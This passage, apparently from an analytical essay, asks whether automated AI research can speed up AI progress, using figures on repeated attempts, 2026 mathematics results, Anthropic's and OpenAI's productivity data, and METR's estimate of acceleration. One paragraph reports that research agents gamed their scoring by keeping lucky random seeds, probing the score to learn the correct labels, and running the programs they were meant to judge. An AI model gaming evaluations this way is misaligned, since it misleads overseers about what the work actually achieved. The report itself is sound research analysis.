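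Jones finds some evidence that real ideas have thin tails. In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, valuable new ideas arrive at a constant rate, and each is large. With thin tails, new ideas bring smaller gains, so steady growth needs more and more of them. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially, which is consistent with thin tails. This is only weak evidence against relying on a large number of attempts, because researchers have many reasons to publish and patent more, and the figures cover the whole economy.

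### When a million attempts count as far fewer

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Copies of one AI system share the same training, so they may also fail on the same problems. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system can solve a given problem at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is one in a million, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in a million attempts. The true chance is about 1%, even with a billion attempts, because in the other 99% of cases every copy fails.

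In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude the same open research problem and sorted their ideas into 11 families of method. Without guidance, even nine agents soon converged on a few families, such as training a model on its own answers. When the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, the agents kept exploring diverse methods, progressed faster and reached a higher score.

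Asking Claude to write a large pool of ideas in advance did not solve the problem, because most of the ideas used the same few methods. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it. Assigning starting directions is an easy remedy, but people supplied those directions. They can spread agents across approaches that someone already knows about, but are less helpful for finding approaches that neither the people nor the model would consider. Using models from several companies might help more, if their training differs enough.

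Researchers duplicate each other's work even when they don't share blind spots, and λ in the growth equation measures this duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technology as a whole, so 100 times the research effort speeds up progress about 30-fold. The paper cites an argument that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability as the profession expands. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, so their λ could be closer to 1, unless their similarity leads them to duplicate more of each other's work.

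MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a more pessimistic model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, until almost all the useful work left is waiting for experiments that must run in sequence. The pace of progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. In this model, ten million times the effort speeds up progress about 13-fold. With a λ of 0.75, the same increase in effort would speed up progress about 180,000-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

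Running many experiments at once can reduce the number of successive rounds that some research requires. Suppose a new training method involves 20 design choices with two options each, and the better option for each choice depends on the earlier choices. A laboratory can settle the choices one at a time, or test all the combinations of several choices in one round.

| Choices settled per round | Rounds | Total tests |
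|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

If the imagined laboratory can run 1,024 tests in parallel, it can finish in a tenth of the rounds. Finishing in a single round would take about a million tests, or more than eight years of its chips' time. Running tests in parallel also fails when a step needs the previous step's output, as when one stage of training starts from the model that an earlier stage produced.

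### Finding the good idea in the pile

Suppose the million AI researchers propose one idea each, and exactly one idea is good. Testing them all would take the laboratory 100 months. Suppose an AI reviewer screens the proposals first, and passes the good idea along with 1% of the bad ones. About 10,000 ideas would remain, and finding the good one would still take up to a month of the laboratory's entire experiment compute.

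The reviewer has saved more than eight years of testing, so thinking that takes little compute replaces a great deal of compute here. But if only one idea in a billion were good, the same reviewer would leave ten million candidates, which would take 83 years to test. To cut that to one month, the reviewer would have to pass no more than one bad idea in 100,000.

Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If two independent reviewers each pass 1% of bad ideas, about 100 of the original million remain. If both are copies of the same system, they may pass the same bad ideas, so the second review may filter out few of them. Reviewers can also reject the good idea. If each independently did so 20% of the time, at least one of the two would reject it 36% of the time.

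Unusual ideas are probably the easiest to reject by mistake. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, so human reviewers might have stopped that work. They also found that many principled-sounding ideas did not work. Both kinds of error make it hard to choose ideas without testing them.

If a test wrongly approves 5% of bad ideas, testing 10,000 bad ideas produces about 500 false successes. If the errors are random, repeating the test on those leaves about 25, and another repeat leaves about one. This requires only about 5% more tests. Repetition doesn't remove errors that recur every time, such as when tests on small models approve a method that never works in large ones.

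When ideas vary continuously in quality, the idea with the highest test score is usually both good and lucky. If quality and test errors follow bell curves of the same width, luck accounts for half of the winner's apparent lead on average. The laboratory still gets about 71% of the improvement that perfect tests would have found, so trying many ideas remains useful. It becomes much less useful when a few tests have large errors or loopholes, because the more ideas the laboratory tries, the more likely it is that the top score comes from a loophole.

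The expense of checking also limits how much AI can save by making attempts cheaper:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ p

If an attempt costs $1,000 and checking it costs $1, making attempts 1,000 times cheaper cuts the cost per success about 500-fold. If each check is a training run that costs $100,000, the same change saves only about 1%. More attempts would then hardly help, and the laboratory would need better ideas, better filters or cheaper checks. Anthropic already describes something similar in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that working with highly capable models has produced far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

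### One working route or fifty obstacles

Even a single good idea could matter a great deal if research needs only one way forward. In his Forethought note on limited compute, Davidson contrasts a "weakest link" view of research, in which any scarce input holds up everything, with a "strongest link" view, in which one workable route is enough. Laboratories could extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools, design much better experiments, or use models to produce data for later models. A shortage of chips would stop progress only if it blocked all these routes, and researchers would choose the one it affected least.

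If each of four routes independently has a 30% chance of working, there is a 76% chance that at least one works. If all four would fail for the same reason, the chance is 30%. Davidson's routes share this kind of risk, since all of them use chips to some extent and may need tests on large models. A software intelligence explosion also requires more than one success. Building tools around an existing model might bring a large improvement and then stop producing gains, and researchers would need another route to continue.

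A sceptic can do the opposite calculation. Suppose AI must overcome 50 separate obstacles before it can do everything, and it has a 95% chance of overcoming each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of overcoming all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 61%.

The usual reply is that researchers can bypass many obstacles. If only ten of the 50 are unavoidable, the chance of success rises from 8% to 60%. It is also about 60% if researchers must get past all 50 but have an 80% chance of finding a way around any obstacle they cannot overcome directly. The obstacles may also have a common cause. If one better learning algorithm would remove all of them, and researchers have a 95% chance of finding it, the overall chance of success is also 95%. In many cases, failure would only delay progress, because AI researchers can try again the following year.

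Each calculation is correct for the situation it describes, and long-tail capabilities probably involve some of both situations. A robot that can do everything in a hospital must master many separate tasks, while a laboratory trying to make training cheaper can use any method that works. The 8% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about AI that is better than people at *everything*, but it has little bearing on whether AI research can keep advancing.

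### Which obstacles volume can remove

The long tail has several possible causes, and more attempts help with some much more than others.

| Cause | Example | Does volume help? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare idea | A model design that works better on the same chips and data | Yes, if the laboratory can recognise it |
| Missing information about the world | How customers will respond to a new product | Only through better choices of what to measure |
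| A physical need for scale or time | How a treatment affects patients after ten years | Only if another route exists |

With a rare idea, everything the laboratory needs is already in its computers, and more attempts raise the chance of finding it.

Missing information is different because a correct guess looks just like a wrong one. Suppose success depends on 20 yes-or-no facts that nobody has recorded. About a million guesses would cover every possible combination, but no amount of thinking would show which one was right, whereas 20 measurements would. The AI researchers can still help by working out which facts matter and how to measure them efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results.

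Some obstacles require a large training run or a long wait. A million training runs of 10^20 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but none of them produces the larger model. Testing a drug on a million people for a week does not show its effects after ten years. Researchers can avoid the large run or the long wait only if they find a substitute, such as a method that gives a small model the same ability or an early sign of the drug's later effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that high-quality simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as materials science and pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. Researchers must still check a simulation against reality before relying on it.

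The causes can also overlap. The sample-efficient learning algorithm that Davidson expects would be a rare idea, but would also reduce the need for real-world data. Searching for such an algorithm is the most promising way to use many research attempts against the long tail, because a single discovery could reduce many obstacles at once. The human brain makes premise 1 more plausible here than for most imagined breakthroughs, but it does not show how likely an attempt is to find such an algorithm, or whether the algorithm would run well on today's chips.

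### The mathematics results of 2026

The most striking recent evidence about automated research comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

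Problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were being solved much more slowly before August 2025. Over the 20 months to that August, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on a website that tracks them, and in some cases someone had only found or verified an older solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Thousands of mathematicians had missed these solutions, as we would expect if the argument for volume were right. But most of the October results did not come from huge numbers of attempts. OpenAI said that a single AI agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on average, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. At least one result was an exception, a proof that rules out part of the region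 where the Riemann hypothesis could have failed. OpenAI used a different procedure for it, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing.

OpenAI reached this volume mainly by giving the model many problems, about 4,000 in all. About 9% produced a result and 6% a complete solution. How much repeated attempts would add is unclear. If the model had a 9% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts at each would give results on about 60% of them. If it could handle 9% of the problems and had no chance on the rest, ten attempts would add nothing. The actual gain is probably in between, and a published record of repeated attempts would show where.

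Reports of successes alone can't show whether a very large number of research attempts can overcome the tail. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

The October results also don't look like the product of blind search. Trying possibilities one after another is naturally suited to finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim, but only 21% of the results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements by argument.

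Some of the success may come from combining ideas that no single person would have brought together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a specialised trick that he had several times used in unexpected places. It appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". This fits Weitzman's picture of ideas as combinations. A model can try thousands of such tricks on every problem, while one mathematician knows only a few. AI research also has many separate specialities, so the same advantage could help there even without more attempts.

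Mathematical results can be checked with unusually little effort. The proof about the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of what it proves takes nine lines. Once someone has written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, people need to check little more than those nine lines. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, so some errors had got through in work that no computer had checked.

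A failed proof wastes only the attempt and a little checking, so a success rate of 9%, or even one in 10,000, can be worthwhile. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a new training method, so researchers have to test it by training models. The mathematics results therefore strongly support the claim that AI can find ideas that people have missed, but only weakly support the claim that it can do so in AI research without much compute.

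A correct result may also have no immediate use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expected practical uses to follow once mathematicians or AI systems had understood and applied the ideas. A proof is a success in itself in mathematics, but an AI laboratory needs ideas that improve its models.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

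Wen and colleagues' experiment with nine copies of Claude comes closer to AI research. The problem was how people might supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. A model with half a billion parameters stood in for the people, and one with four billion stood in for the more capable system. The small model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the aim was to train the larger model on those labels without the errors reducing its performance. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

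Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments, and shared code and findings. When the agents were not given separate starting directions, they still reached almost three times the human score.

The gap exaggerates Claude's advantage, because the agents worked far more hours than the two people and could invent methods instead of tuning existing ones. The result is still impressive for research that nobody directed step by step. Anthropic chose the problem partly because it is easy to score, and each training run took less than two hours.

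The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit as many answers as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct labels. In a coding version of the problem, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

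The best method still worked on new subjects. Without any change to its basic design, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

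This was one trial of one method, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted it badly, so it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas cannot work at larger scale. But it shows how making many attempts can go wrong when the small-scale test differs from the real goal. The agents had hundreds of hours to find whatever raised the score on two small models, and some of what they found may have been specific to those models.

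The experiment also suggests that feedback matters more than the number of ideas. In smaller trials during development, agents did much worse when they had to work through ideas written in advance than when they could change course after early results. An agent that sees why a training run failed can fix a setting and try again, whereas a simple search that records only the score may abandon a good idea. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, by contrast, AI systems tended to rely on their first attempts. The formula for repeated independent attempts leaves out this kind of learning, so it can underestimate the chance of success for a small group of agents that learn from failures and overestimate it for a large group that repeats them.

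Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. They recommend giving agents several datasets during the search and testing the results on entirely new ones. That would reduce false successes, but each added dataset makes a test more expensive, and testing on a full-scale commercial model would add much more to the cost.

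### The training-speed test

Checking is even easier in a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite and time the code an unlimited number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

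Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real-world improvement in training speed, because it depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all started with the same code. It is good evidence that Claude has become far better at improving something it can measure quickly. It does not show that the gain came from more attempts, because the models also changed and Anthropic did not report how many versions each one tried.

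The result has some direct value for AI research because faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies have already optimised their real training code, though, so the remaining gains there are probably much smaller than 52-fold. With faster code, timing a run also shows immediately whether a change has worked, but a new learning algorithm is much harder to judge.

A direct test of whether more attempts can overcome the tail would keep the AI system fixed and vary the number of attempts. For example, a laboratory could give the same model 10, 1,000 and 100,000 independent attempts to improve a training method, use small tests to choose the best result from each group, and then try those three results in a much larger model. If the largest group's advantage survived in the larger model, the extra attempts would be improving more than small-test results. The three large runs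 would take a lot of compute, but far less than testing every idea at that scale.

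## From faster tasks to faster progress: what laboratories have measured

Making a small training program run 52 times as fast is a gain on one task. AI companies have also reported how much more their researchers get done and how fast their models are improving. The figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- *Speed on one task* is how much sooner someone finishes a given job, such as writing a program, with AI than without it.
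- *Output per researcher* is how much more useful research one person completes. Greenblatt gives an exact version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy for them to lose all AI help but do four hours of work in every hour.
- *The pace of AI progress* is how quickly models become more capable.

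### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a calculation depends on how long the rest takes. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1−f) + f/s]

Suppose a researcher spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI makes 8 times faster. Those 32 hours shrink to 4 and the other 8 stay the same, so a week's work takes 12 hours, about 3.3 times faster overall. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would still limit the overall speed-up to 10 times.

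| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 8 times faster | If AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

In practice, researchers do more of whatever work has become faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing each kind of work in the same proportions. Someone who can get a program written in ten minutes will ask for programs that she would never have bothered to write by hand, and her speed on those is a poor measure of how much more research she completes. METR therefore distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work as a whole.

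### Eight times the code

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's codebase per day stayed about the same between 2021 and 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

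Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

The question's wording excludes projects done only because AI made them easy, but people are also poor judges of their own speed. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers were about 20% slower with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better, and METR can no longer easily repeat the trial because programmers prefer not to work without AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of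 its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers also reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they really produce 8 times as much code. He assumes that coding took half of their time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, research output per researcher then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

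The answer barely changes with σ, which here measures how easily coding can replace other research work, such as planning experiments. (It is separate from the σ for labour and compute.)

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
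| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to other tasks when coding gets faster. They would then produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If coding is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same increase.

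Amdahl's law assumes a σ of zero, at which code output could at most double, so the eightfold rise rules that value out. Kwa also considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would mean that researchers hardly code any more. Tadepalli's model of the long tail has a σ of 0.61 between research tasks, which is compatible with Kwa's limit.

The limit depends on the accuracy of the code figures, however, and AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.8 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then be much harder to dismiss, because it would require only a 20-fold speed-up in coding, with researchers still spending 11% of their time on it.

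Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. He estimates that, if AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, output per researcher rose 2.3-fold to 2.7-fold, or about twofold after correcting for longer code. His central estimate is 2.5-fold.

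### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Until June, the agents had worked less in total than people. It also reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

An agent's working day is not equivalent to a person's. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

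Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase. It expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks hardest to automate and compute may become a tighter limit.

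OpenAI's security measures provide a small test of how scarce compute already is. On 7 August the company restricted its new Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used most of them for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If researchers had been short of ideas or time, more of the chips would probably have sat idle. However, the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the originals, and the evidence covers only one week at one company.

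### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half of its full-time staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

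The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers mostly well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
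| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models matter to this estimate. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise followed the old trend. Including the unreleased models makes that argument harder to maintain. METR took the scores from Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself.

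METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors helped start it in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80% figure, along with other evidence, to avoid helping competitors.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

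A factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

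### Cotra's reading

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
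2. Research labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If only labour increases, it must therefore rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace, perhaps 10 times as much labour as they would have without AI.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from software. If the share was half, software must now improve 3 times as fast as before; if it was two-thirds, 2.5 times. Both shares are roughly in line with published estimates, although the lowest estimate, 34%, would require software to improve nearly 4 times as fast.

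Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their gain at about 12-fold. A tenfold gain would mean that each researcher fits ten days of thinking, coding and meetings into one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

She then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who build still better models sooner. On what she calls the naive extrapolation, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. Compounding can easily produce such dates. If one generation of models took six months to develop and each later one took half as long as the last, any number of generations would fit into a year.

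METR's data contain only one rise in the pace, which is not enough to show that more will follow. Cotra's third step also makes the extrapolation harder to sustain. Suppose labour and experiment compute each supplied half of the growth in research effort. For software to keep improving 3 times as fast, total effort has to grow 3 times as fast. If the growth of compute doesn't change, all of the increase has to come from labour, which then has to grow 5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. That is about 74-fold a year, compared with Tadepalli's figure of 2.4-fold for research staff. A tenfold gain could produce a burst of progress that later fades.

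### What else could have doubled the pace

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Progress at the frontier had already roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their pace rose by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same technique later. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time.

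This explanation fits the timing well and is consistent with METR's view that AI was not the only cause at the start. It also predicts that progress will stay on its new, steeper line instead of accelerating further. The latest scores hint at further acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points between June and November, a rate of nearly 40 points a year, compared with about 29 on METR's trend line. But the June model was public and the November model was not, so the comparison exaggerates the pace. OpenAI may also have had its second speed-up, since its pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, although there is another possible explanation for that.

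A single large improvement could also look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which Todd wrote in the spring, had suggested that Mythos was ahead of trend because of an unusually large training run. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but a one-time jump would still mean that the continuing effect of AI is smaller than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

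Compute for experiments is a stronger candidate. Tadepalli calculates that AI deserves 44% of the credit and extra experiments 36%, which would also undermine Cotra's second step. If Anthropic tripled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, a threefold gain in labour would be enough to triple the pace of software progress. Cotra needs a ninefold gain only because she assumes compute keeps growing at its old rate.

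Extra staff is a weaker explanation. Anthropic has hired steadily for years, so the earlier pace already reflects that growth. Hiring would have to speed up to raise the pace, and Cotra assumes hiring has stayed close to its old rate.

The forecasts made before METR's assessment give reason to take AI's contribution seriously, but they don't settle its size. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In the spring, Todd reported that Greenblatt estimated AI had raised labour productivity by a factor of about 1.6, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a factor of 4.

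### What the gap shows about complements

The gap between 8 times the code and twice the progress does not prove that research inputs are complements, because it would appear even if they were not. Greenblatt's model, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, has no ceiling. The table uses this model to calculate the pace of progress from estimates of output per researcher, assuming that experiment compute stays on its old trend and that software supplied half of past progress.

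| Estimate of output per researcher | Gain in output | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from spring 2026 code figures | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year in which the gain in output was rising, so it is consistent with these results. A large gain on one task becomes a modest gain overall because coding is only part of research, labour is only one input to better software, and software is only one source of progress. Evidence of complementary inputs would look different, with the gain from extra labour continuing to shrink as labour grows.

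Today's data cannot settle whether there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times as much labour speeds it up 2.4-fold to 3.2-fold for any ρ between −0.4 and 0. All of these values are close to Cotra's range of 2 to 3, but the ceiling is about 6-fold at ρ = −0.4 and there is none at ρ = 0.

METR's result is evidence against the strictest views. At the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the wider economy, unlimited labour would speed up software progress by only 35%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out limits this strong, because compute growth has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, this test is less clear, since labour and compute may both have grown faster than before.

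Since METR's assessment, Davidson considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely and expects full automation of AI research much sooner. He has learned most about how much research labour better models supply. He has learned less about whether compute will become a limit, because he always thought that was more likely to happen later, after labour had grown much further.

### The 15% threshold

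Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, so twice the pace of progress does not mean that progress can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for progress to keep accelerating after human labour and compute stop growing, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% a point, based on the speed-ups that engineers reported.

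A small difference in the return per point compounds quickly. Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year on METR's trend line. At 9% a point, productivity would rise 12-fold in a year, and at 15% it would rise 58-fold. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff now report matches the lower figure. If AI had already doubled their productivity before the year began, the return was only about 6% a point.

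On this rough calculation, the autumn measurements barely change the estimate, which remains well short of the threshold, and do not make it much more reliable. Staff may overestimate their gains, in which case the true return is even lower. But Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. If the same models gained only half as many points on Epoch's scale, a rise of about 8-fold would meet the threshold, and the staff estimates would exceed it.

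The threshold can also change, because it depends on how many points a given improvement in algorithms adds and on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Davidson thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If each improvement now adds more points, a return below 15% could be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

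They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With the figures on algorithms and spending, economists could check whether Anthropic's software really improved 3 times as fast and how much extra compute that took.

### Growth spurts

Even if the return rises above the threshold, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *growth spurts* for acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stops because the strength of the feedback changes. One way to get a spurt is for AI to improve only part of the software. Suppose training a model takes two stages, and AI can improve the first but not the second. If A₁ and A₂ measure how efficient the stages are, total efficiency, A, follows:

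1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each term in the formula is the compute that one stage needs, and their sum is the total compute required. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of a researcher's time. Suppose the first stage uses 90% of the compute at the start.

| Improvement in the first stage | Total efficiency | Effect of a further 1% improvement in the first stage | Second stage's share of compute |
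|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 0.47% | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 0.01% | 99% |

The first tenfold improvement makes training 5.3 times as efficient, but the second adds only a further factor of 1.7, and the third adds 8%. If AI learned to improve the second stage tenfold after improving the first 100-fold, total efficiency would jump from 9.2 to 53 times its original level, and a new spurt would begin. Progress could continue for a long time in such spurts, stalling whenever AI reached a part of the work that it could not yet improve.

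The division of compute between stages would be a better guide to when a spurt will end than the pace of progress, which looks much the same at the start of a long spurt as at the start of a short one. In this example, the second stage's share of compute rises from 10% to 53% while total efficiency is still improving quickly, so a company that tracked this share would see the limit approaching before progress stalled.
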